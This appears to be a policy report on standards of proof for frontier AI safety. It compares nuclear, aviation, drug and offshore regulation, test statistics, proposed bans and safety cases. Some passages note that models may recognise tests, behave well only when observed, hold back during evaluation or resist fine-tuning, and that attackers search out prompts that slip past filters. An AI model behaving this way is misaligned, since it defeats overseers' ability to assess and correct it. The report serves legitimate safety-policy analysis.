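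The weak point in the system is an exemption for ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Companies have long been able to make that judgement themselves without telling the FDA. In 2022 almost 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour. The FDA did not conclude until 2024 that the flour didn't qualify for the exemption.

### Britain's rule on reasonable precautions

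British safety law mostly requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, staff guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can decline a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

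The gross disproportion test tilts ordinary cost-benefit analysis towards safety. In the invented case, the filters on biology questions cost $10 million and a dangerous model caused an average loss of $10 billion. If the chance of danger is 0.05%, the average loss is $5 million, so an economist would leave the filters off even if they worked perfectly. A British inspector would probably require them, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the chance is 0.001%, the average loss is $100,000, the filters cost 100 times as much, and the developer could reasonably refuse. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, but the larger the risk, the more disproportionate the cost must be to justify refusing. The rule also lets the regulator ask for a cheap precaution without first deciding whether the model is dangerous.

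HSE says that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has complied with ALARP. Its general policy treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public in most circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

In most cases inspectors from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judge compliance by "good practice", meaning the controls that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law. A new technology may have no good practice of its own, in which case companies must follow whatever existing practice applies and work out from first principles what more they could do. HSE also warns its inspectors not to treat a standard as mandatory just because a few employers have adopted it. Under that approach, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview would not automatically oblige its competitors to show the same caution.

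Because the test is flexible, people argue about how strictly officials apply it. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government appointed to review nuclear regulation, reported complaints that the interpretation of "reasonably practicable" had encouraged risk aversion and raised costs. Its final report recommended that ministers direct regulators on how to interpret ALARP, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. In a statement in UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), a minister called the system "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" but credited Britain with a strong safety culture. These developments leave the 1949 test in place but could change how much a company has to spend to pass it.

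### Piper Alpha

Britain applies ALARP to offshore oil and gas through safety cases because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The fire spread to the pipelines that linked the platform to its neighbours, and 167 men died.

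Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster found that the company's system for telling one shift about another's repairs had broken down. A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks earlier, but Cullen considered the inspection too superficial to be a useful test of safety. The department responsible for offshore safety also promoted oil production. Cullen's 1990 report recommended moving responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It also recommended replacing much of the checking against detailed rules with a duty on the operator to explain, in a safety case, how it had found and controlled its major hazards. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

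British waters have seen no platform disaster on that scale since. That is encouraging, but equipment and working practices also changed over the same period, so it is unclear how much the safety cases contributed.

| Industry | Legal wording | Number used | Main evidence | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | "Reasonable assurance" of adequate protection | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 and large early release below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
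| British workplaces, including nuclear sites | Risk "as low as reasonably practicable" | For the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable | Accepted good practice, comparison of cost and risk | Japan's Fukushima accident prompted reviews in Britain too |
| US airliners | Catastrophic failures "extremely improbable" | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Hazard analysis, verification, service records | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 |
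| US medicines | "Substantial evidence" of effectiveness | None in the statute; about a 1 in 40 chance of a lucky pass per trial by convention | Controlled trials | Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 |
| US food additives | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | Usually 1/100 of the harmless animal dose | Toxicity studies | Tara flour illnesses, 2022 |
| British offshore oil and gas | ALARP, shown in an accepted safety case | No single limit in the regulations | The operator's safety case, inspections | Piper Alpha, 1988, under the earlier rules |

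### What the thresholds rest on

Regulators could set numerical limits for reactors and airliners because they already knew a great deal about the machines. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) recounts that the NRC's predecessor licensed the first reactors one at a time, relying largely on staff judgement and broad qualitative requirements. The NRC began to calculate the risk of whole plants only in the 1970s, set its safety goals in 1986 and published the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998. Frontier AI is much closer to the start of this process than to the end.

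The biggest gap between AI and other high-risk industries is in knowledge of how systems fail. Engineers have measured for decades how often pumps wear out and valves stick. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that assurance normally depends on understanding how a system works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for behaviour a machine has learned. Developers rely instead on external tests, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods deliver "very low confidence". They contrast two arguments that a civil reactor will not explode like a bomb. The first is that the core does not contain enough fissile material, and the second is that an accident is very unlikely to bring the material together in the wrong way. The first is much stronger because it rules the event out by design. An inability argument for an AI model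 is closer to the second, though it sounds like the first, because its evidence is a set of failed attempts to get the model to do something dangerous.

Frontier AI models are used so heavily that their operating records are enormous. These records are useful for finding common faults, such as wrong answers, and for seeing how people try to get past filters. They are much less useful for estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe, because a year without one is almost as likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 as if it is one in 10,000. Records also become less useful when the design changes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance cautions that decades of experience with large water-cooled reactors may apply less well to new kinds of reactor, even though the same physics governs both.

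Stable designs are another condition that AI meets poorly. An aircraft type may fly for 30 years, and its maker needs approval for significant changes. AI developers replace models within months and can add new tools to an existing model at any time. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. A general-purpose model can't be assessed for one specific use in this way, because customers will use it for purposes its developer doesn't know about.

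A government can supply independent inspectors without any scientific advance, but the United States has mostly chosen to rely on voluntary access to new AI models. The nuclear industry shows that inspection also has to be maintained, because a standard such as "reasonable assurance" can remain in force while the number of people able to check it falls. In 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier safety authorisations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) for reactors those departments have tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics fear this could bypass independent civilian oversight, and that the NRC says it will still conduct its own reviews. It also quotes an NRC commissioner who told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced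 people.

### Does the comparison help or mislead?

Kierans and colleagues call nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, since either could cause harm beyond any company's ability to pay. They would borrow detailed documentation and outside validation from aviation, and they say these practices have enabled innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, though they offer no figures. They also think courts could act without a new statute. In a 1932 American case, a court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radio receivers, even though going without was common in the trade. By the same reasoning, they argue, a court could hold an AI developer to the government's voluntary risk-management framework even if its competitors ignored it.

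Kierans and colleagues cite the objection that AI lacks the central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes associated with nuclear weapons. They answer that their comparison is with civilian power stations. This answers the point about weapons but not the one about physical constraints. A reactor holds a known quantity of fuel, so engineers can bound what its worst accident would release, but nobody has a comparable measure for an AI model. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities, be dangerous while still in development and be used in unpredictable ways. Under those conditions, using the figure "one in a billion" for AI would present a guess as a measurement.

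Bloomfield and Rushby want to apply the engineering discipline of these industries to AI, but say bluntly that AI is far from meeting it. In 2024 they found that none of the company or national frameworks they examined dealt with safety requirements or with backup components to compensate for a weakly tested model. Most of the safeguards were adjustments to the model itself, which they liken to a fox guarding the henhouse. They argue that trying harder with everyday methods will not make AI as reliable as critical systems, because those systems require different development methods. They recommend working through representative uses in detail and surrounding the model with "guards", simpler components that check its behaviour and that engineers can verify thoroughly.

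Other industries' safety practices are more useful for comparison than their numerical limits, because a numerical limit makes sense only with a reliable estimate of the risk. A ban on single points of failure, a presumption in favour of cheap precautions and an inspector who does not work for the developer all make sense without one. The hypothetical developer's proposal to release its model without biology safeguards would fail an equivalent of aviation's ban on single points of failure, because if one test result were wrong, nothing else would stop a novice from misusing the model.

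Misuse complicates the parallel further because attackers, unlike worn valves, look for ways around backup systems. Nuclear regulators have a partial answer in the "design basis threat", a description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand. A regulator could write one for the invented case, describing, say, a person with no biology training who works for six months with a budget of $50,000 and unlimited use of the model. The developer would then have a specific claim to support, and outsiders could judge whether its volunteers and exercises came close to matching that description. Someone would still have to decide whether the description was pessimistic enough, and aircraft and reactor designers have sometimes got that kind of judgement wrong.

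## Could a developer be made to prove that a model is safe?

Several researchers and lawmakers want developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Almost none of them mean mathematical proof. Some would require a file of evidence for each model, while others would halt the training of advanced models, possibly for decades.

### What the proposals would require

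Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argued in a 2023 online post that companies should supply positive evidence that their models are safe, as drug companies do for their drugs, and that a government or government-approved body should review it. He objected that some people who test models for dangerous abilities treated a model as safe whenever testers found nothing wrong. He conceded that nobody could yet say what evidence would establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and thought society should err on the side of caution until somebody could.

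*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper by Wasil and colleagues, turns the idea into a procedure. The regulator lists the catastrophes it is worried about and sets a maximum acceptable risk for each, and the developer has to show that its activities stay below every limit. Purely as an illustration, the paper suggests limits of one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. The paper doesn't specify whether these limits apply per year, per model or to the whole industry, or how confident the regulator must be that the risk is below them. A real regulator would have to specify both.

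The evidence could come from the model's outputs, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. The paper describes a test that a regulator could set for evidence about internal workings. Testers would give the developer perhaps 100 models that behave identically, some of which follow instructions only when they appear to be observed. The developer would have to identify the deceptive ones using only its tools for examining a model's internal workings. According to the paper, there was no known case as of 2024 in which such tools had produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The developer would also need to show that it could protect the model from theft and respond to an emergency.

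The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The statement appeared in October 2025 with signatories as varied as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. The requirement for scientific consensus is a standard of proof, though the text leaves open how broad the consensus must be. Technical evidence could not satisfy the requirement for public support,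 which is about consent.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, some of which are already over the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much.

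The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on calculations weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as many at the start. Governments might lift the halt once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in making AI behave as intended, and once experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions concern the state of the science and of the world's institutions, so a company could not satisfy them by testing its own model.

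In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill permanently bans any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar had set a lower bar in an outline published earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which covered systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as today's best models arguably do already.

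The bill would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

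The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, if they outpaced its safeguards. But the department, not Congress, would decide how strong a developer's evidence had to be.

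Roll Call reports that the bill itself would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. If "capacity" has its usual meaning, a developer could not rely on filters and could make only inability claims. The ban on deception would be even harder to satisfy, because almost any current chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

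The proposals would treat the invented developer very differently. The table assumes that its model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

| Proposal | What would permit release | Use of the volunteer trial |
|---|---|---|
| *Affirmative safety* | Evidence that every listed risk is below the regulator's limit | One piece of evidence among several |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Nothing further, because the model is not superintelligent | None required |
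| Scher and colleagues | Nothing, until governments lift the halt | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A charter and approval from the new department | Evidence that the model lacks a banned capacity |

### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

One reader of Wasil's 2023 post objected that his rule, read most naturally, would stop all AI development. The reader argued that making companies prove safety works when some designs are already known to be safe and a company need only show that it used one. For frontier AI, the reader said, nobody knows of such a design or what a proof would look like.

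Wasil replied that making developers carry the burden of proof is quite different from banning development. Another reader suggested calling it a "burden of evidence", since a company can realistically offer only a record of how hard its testers looked and what they found. That is a fair answer to the charge of demanding certainty, but a standard short of certainty can still be impossible to meet. If a regulator asks for 99% confidence and no existing test can provide it, every applicant will fail until someone invents a better test.

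Scher and colleagues defend that result. They think nobody should build a very powerful system until somebody can tell whether it is safe. They also want the halt to come early, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, they say, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, made a related argument in November 2026. They argued that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them.

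This reply is consistent, but it depends on the severity of the harm as well as the lack of proof. By the error-cost formula, a 10% chance of danger is acceptable only if the benefit of going ahead is more than a ninth of the loss. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and it is hard to think of a benefit worth a ninth of human extinction. But the 10% figure comes from opinion surveys, and some researchers give far lower estimates. The stakes for the invented model were much lower, so under the formula a 4.5% chance of danger was acceptable when the only alternative was to withhold the model.

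ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, objects that the Sanders–Casar ban would sacrifice benefits to Americans and give China an advantage without eliminating the risks. Scher and colleagues partly agree about a halt by one country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is why they propose a treaty. They also concede that their plan carries some authoritarian risk, since it involves tracking chips and researchers, though they think the present course carries more. The Sanders–Casar bill would start the American pause at once and tell the government to seek international agreements, so for some time the country could face the drawbacks of a halt without getting most of its protection.

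Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes something in between. On 30 November 2026 he called for independent safety tests and for government power to block models that fail them, but described a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan needs a pass mark that developers can meet, and how demanding that mark can be depends partly on what tests can establish.

### How much can clean tests show?

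Suppose testers run *n* trials and nothing goes wrong. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, the testers need a run of successes so long that a model at the limit would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that failures occur less than once in a million trials. To show less than one failure in a billion hours, the figure for airliners, they need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the model, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

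Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% requires only a little over twice as many trials, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 7. Making the risk threshold ten times lower requires ten times as many. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4.7 million trials instead of three million to support the same one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence. If the developer changes the model to fix the fault, strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

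In the invented case, suppose 50 volunteers used the model and none completed the exercises. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the success rate, so the result is compatible with one novice in 17 succeeding. Showing a success rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 volunteers with no successes. Even that rate would not meet a yearly limit of one in 100,000 for an actual attack if many people tried. With 100 people a year trying to make a weapon with the model's help, the yearly risk would be about one in 1,000.

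Automated tests are much cheaper than volunteers, and a developer could run three million prompts without great difficulty. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent of one another, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same, and AI tests often break all three assumptions.

Test prompts aren't independent, because testers tend to reuse their own ideas. If three million prompts consist of 3,000 questions, each in 1,000 slightly different wordings, and the model treats the wordings alike, the testers have run only about 3,000 independent trials. They can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

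Tests also differ from real use because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's filters. An ordinary user will almost never type it, but an attacker will search for it, perhaps using another AI system to generate attempts, and can then post it online for others to use. The failure rate among people who want to cause harm could rise from nearly zero to nearly 100% overnight without any change to the model. Even with only ordinary requests, a model that receives a billion a day would fail 1,000 times daily at a rate of one in a million, which is tolerable if the failures are rude answers but not if they are working weapon designs.

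More trials don't help if the model recognises them as tests, because it could pass three million and still fail on its first day in use. *Affirmative safety* notes that experts expect more powerful systems to be better at recognising tests. Once the developer adds new tools, or customers retrain the model on their own data, the earlier trials were run on a different product.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Written exercises only approximate the work of building a weapon, and the first unmistakable loss of control might already be a disaster.

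*Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals in the shuttle's rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident, but Feynman warned that this didn't guarantee a safe next flight unless engineers completely understood the erosion. By the same reasoning, a regulator who wants a very low risk threshold for an AI model will need some explanation of why it can't fail, as well as a count of the times it didn't fail.

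### Could mathematics supply the proof?

A mathematical proof can cover every case, while tests cover only a sample. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should build systems with guarantees of this kind. Above some level of risk or ability, they would make the developer bear the burden of showing the guarantee, with evidence that justifies "high confidence" that the system is safe.

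Their approach has three parts. For an AI system that opens and closes the gates of a dam, for example, the *world model* is a set of equations for how rain, rivers and gate settings change the water level. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of what must not happen, such as water going over the top of the dam. The *verifier* is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the equations allow. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million each year that water goes over the top.

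A mathematical proof of safety applies only to the conditions its equations describe. In 1963 a landslide fell into the reservoir behind the Vajont Dam in Italy and pushed a huge wave over the top. The dam held, but about 2,000 people died. A proof of the dam's safety based on equations for rain and rivers would not have covered the landslide, even if it contained no mistakes.

The effect of this weakness can be calculated much like that of residual doubt. Suppose a developer proves that the yearly risk is one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, in which case the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the proven figure. Extending or rechecking the proof would not change the overall risk, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the world model is incomplete.

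*Affirmative safety* divides proving that a system is safe into two steps. The first is to find a statement which, if true, would be evidence that the system is safe, and the second is to prove that statement. AI has made the second step much easier for many kinds of problem, and AI systems now write very long proofs that a computer can check line by line. According to the paper, a computer can also verify a formal argument too complicated for the developers to understand.

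The hard part is choosing the statement to prove. A conjecture in pure mathematics comes with exact definitions, so a correct proof settles it, but "This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" has no exact definition of "help" or "novice". To state it formally, someone would have to describe what novices already know, what equipment they can buy and how they might combine the model's answers with a textbook or with advice from a rival's model. If the description didn't allow for a novice assembling a plan from ten individually harmless answers, the proof could be correct and the model still dangerous. AI systems might help write better descriptions, but checking a description against the world takes experiments and judgement, so the regulator would still have to decide how sure it should be.

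Proofs can do more with smaller claims. A developer might prove that its software sends every request through the biology filter before the model sees it, so that no user can bypass the filter. This guarantee would be useful because the people who wrote the software know exactly how it is supposed to work, but it would not establish that the filter recognises every dangerous request. Researchers can also sometimes prove that tiny changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, will not change a model's output. As of 2024, *Affirmative safety* found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier systems. As proofs become easier to produce, regulators could reasonably start to ask for them wherever a safeguard is ordinary software, including the simple "guards" around a model that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

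Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, and believe research could produce systems guaranteed to be safe that remain competitive with other AI. That is most plausible for AI with a narrow job in a setting that engineers understand, such as the dam. *Affirmative safety* suggests that if someone invented a safe but more expensive way to build general-purpose models, governments might have to require it above a certain level of ability, since companies could otherwise choose a cheaper method.

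### California's attempt at "reasonable assurance"

California came close to enacting a standard that was demanding but well short of proof. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or that a developer had spent more than $10 million modifying. It aimed to prevent disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. An early version required developers to have "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. American nuclear law uses the same phrase for reactors.

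The bill did not require certainty, although critics attacked it as if it did. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), they said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible". They were right that nobody could meet such a standard, but when the researchers published their letter, the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thinks the phrase was probably removed partly because of this misreading.

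On 15 August 2024, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for a group that supported the bill, explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts would consider, among other things, the quality of the developer's safety plan and how the developer had investigated the risks.

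The new words changed what the developer had to show. "Reasonable assurance" requires the developer to have good grounds for believing that the model is safe enough. In the invented case, a dangerous model would pass the volunteer trial 90% of the time, so a pass gives hardly any grounds for that belief. "Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct. If most companies ran similar trials, the developer could argue that it had behaved as a reasonable company would, even though the trial could barely detect danger. The argument would not always succeed, since an American court once held tugboat owners at fault for following a careless custom of their trade.

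"Reasonable care" had advantages for both sides because courts have centuries of experience with it, whereas nobody knew how a judge would apply "reasonable assurance" to an AI model. Brookings concludes that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but gave more legal certainty. It adds that ordinary negligence law already required reasonable care of AI developers, so this part of the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty.

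The amendments also changed when the state could act, which probably mattered more than the wording. Under the earlier version, California's attorney general could have sued a company for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. At Anthropic's request, the amended bill allowed a suit only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. A developer with a poor trial could therefore have released its model, and a court would have examined the trial only at that point. The amendments also dropped the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for false statements about safety. Developers would still have had to publish their safety plans, with redactions, and hire outside auditors every year.

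After Wiener gave up the stricter standard of proof, the legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

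## What is a safety case, and how is one judged?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It suits a regulator who wants firmer support than "reasonable care" provides but accepts that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision such as a release. Reviewers then look for faults in it, and a board or regulator decides whether the argument is good enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the reforms that followed the Piper Alpha disaster.

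Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that a safety case must be about outcomes. The developer has to explain why its results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just list the tests it ran or the standards it followed. The burden of proof lies with the developer because the reader treats the system as unsafe until the explanation is convincing. A safety case also goes further than the general safety policies that AI companies publish. Such a policy might let the company release any model that scores below a certain level on a biology test. A safety case for one model would also have to explain why a model below that level is safe.

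### The parts of a safety case

The *scope* states which system the case covers, who can use it, what safeguards it has and how long the argument remains valid. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. They allow for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements go beyond this, the developer must write a new case.

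The *top claim* is the conclusion the decision-maker has to accept or reject. In the same sketch, the top claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. *Sub-claims* are smaller statements that together imply the top claim. The developer keeps dividing them until each is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as test results or expert reports. *Assumptions* are conditions the developer takes for granted in the argument, for example that nobody steals the model. A good case also lists *known doubts* and explains why the developer thinks the remaining ones are tolerable.

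Safety cases can be very long, so engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top. In one common notation, *claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE), an argument explains each link in the tree. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of link. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about what matters with one about something measurable, as when a developer tests people on written exercises instead of on making a weapon. Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to data.

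Each link also needs a warrant, a side-claim explaining why the link holds. Suppose a company claims that it could take a dangerous model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack, because it needs one day to detect the attack, five to revise its safety case and one to shut the model down. The warrant is that these steps follow one another without delay. A reviewer who sees the warrant written down will probably ask whether it is true.

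The other common notation, *goal structuring notation* (GSN), presents the same logic with different names and shapes. Claims are called "goals" and drawn as rectangles. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the lower goals support the one above. The evidence at the bottom is called a "solution" and drawn as a circle. Both notations make gaps in an argument easier to spot, though neither makes the argument sound. For instance, Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for cyberattack risk because it attaches evidence to a claim with no argument in between.

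### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could use into four families and compares them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the robber is a baby who can't walk yet. In a *control* argument, he is in jail. In a *trustworthiness* argument, he could steal the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. These three support the inability, safeguards and alignment claims described earlier, respectively. In a *deference* argument, the owner has hired a security firm and trusts its manager's word that the diamond is safe, just as a developer might rely on a credible AI adviser's judgement that another model is safe.

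Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in that order as models improve. They rate tests for dangerous abilities as practical and potentially very strong evidence, but expect inability arguments to fail for models that can do half the mental work in a large economy, because such models would probably have some of those abilities. Anthropic's move from an inability claim to filters for Mythos Preview fits this pattern.

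Trustworthiness arguments could cover more capable models, but the developer has to show that a model isn't behaving well only until it finds a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that showing this would probably require fundamental research advances. Deference arguments have a similar problem, because someone must first show that the AI adviser is trustworthy.

### An inability argument for the invented case

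The developer in the invented case could turn its test results into a short inability argument. The argument covers one version of the model, which the company will run on its own servers for a year without letting customers retrain it. The top claim is that, during that year, the model will not give anyone without biology training real help in making a known biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues' standard structure for inability arguments supplies six sub-claims.

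| Sub-claim | Developer's evidence | A reviewer's likely doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the main ways a novice could use the model to make such a weapon | A list drawn up by its specialists | The list may omit a route, such as combining the model with a rival's |
| A novice who fails the written exercises with the model's help would also fail to make the weapon | The exercises follow the steps of the real task | A real novice would have months to try again, not an afternoon |
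| Novices who use the model fail the exercises | None of 50 volunteers completed them | The result is compatible with a success rate of up to 6% |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Specialists pushed the model further and found nothing | Nobody retrained the model to do the exercises, and it may have held back |
| The model will not become more dangerous during the year | Customers cannot retrain it | Users may find better prompts or connect it to new tools |
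| The testers were as resourceful as real attackers | The specialists' qualifications | A few specialists had weeks, while millions of users will have a year |

Most of the developer's effort went into the third sub-claim, which is the easiest to support. The fourth is much weaker. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model, which means training it on worked examples of the test tasks. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability, but there may have been too few examples, or the model may be able to do the task in a way the examples don't show. They also warn that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

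The developer could also show a *margin of safety* by testing easier versions of each task. A small improvement in prompting would be unlikely to make the model dangerous if volunteers who used it failed even the simplest exercise, but it might if they completed four exercises out of five.

### Looking for defeaters

Reviewers use the term *defeater* for a fact or doubt that would weaken part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe three types, all of which could affect the invented case. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim, as when an outside tester finds a novice who completes the exercises with the model's help. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when records show that half the volunteers gave up after ten minutes. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim, such as the earlier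 worry that the exercises were too hard for anyone to pass.

Under Assurance 2.0, a method devised by Bloomfield and Rushby, the developer must deal with every defeater by refuting it with evidence or by changing the system or the argument. It can openly accept a minor remaining doubt after assessing the risk. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater, the affected claim and every claim above it, including the top claim, count as unsupported.

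A team is badly placed to find the defeaters in its own argument. Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that a team trying to demonstrate safety may choose test tasks less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. They recommend a process like a trial, in which one side makes the best argument for safety and others try to break it. The challengers would come first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. The paper cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

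### How doubts add up

A top claim that depends on several sub-claims is less certain than any one of them. Suppose a reviewer of the invented case has 90% confidence in the list of routes, 80% in the exercises as a stand-in for the real task, 95% in the volunteers' results, 70% in the attempt to draw out the model's full ability, 90% in its staying the same and 80% in the testers' resourcefulness. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer can multiply these figures to get about 34% confidence in the top claim. If they are not, the reviewer can add up the doubts, which total 95%, and conclude that confidence should be at least 5%.

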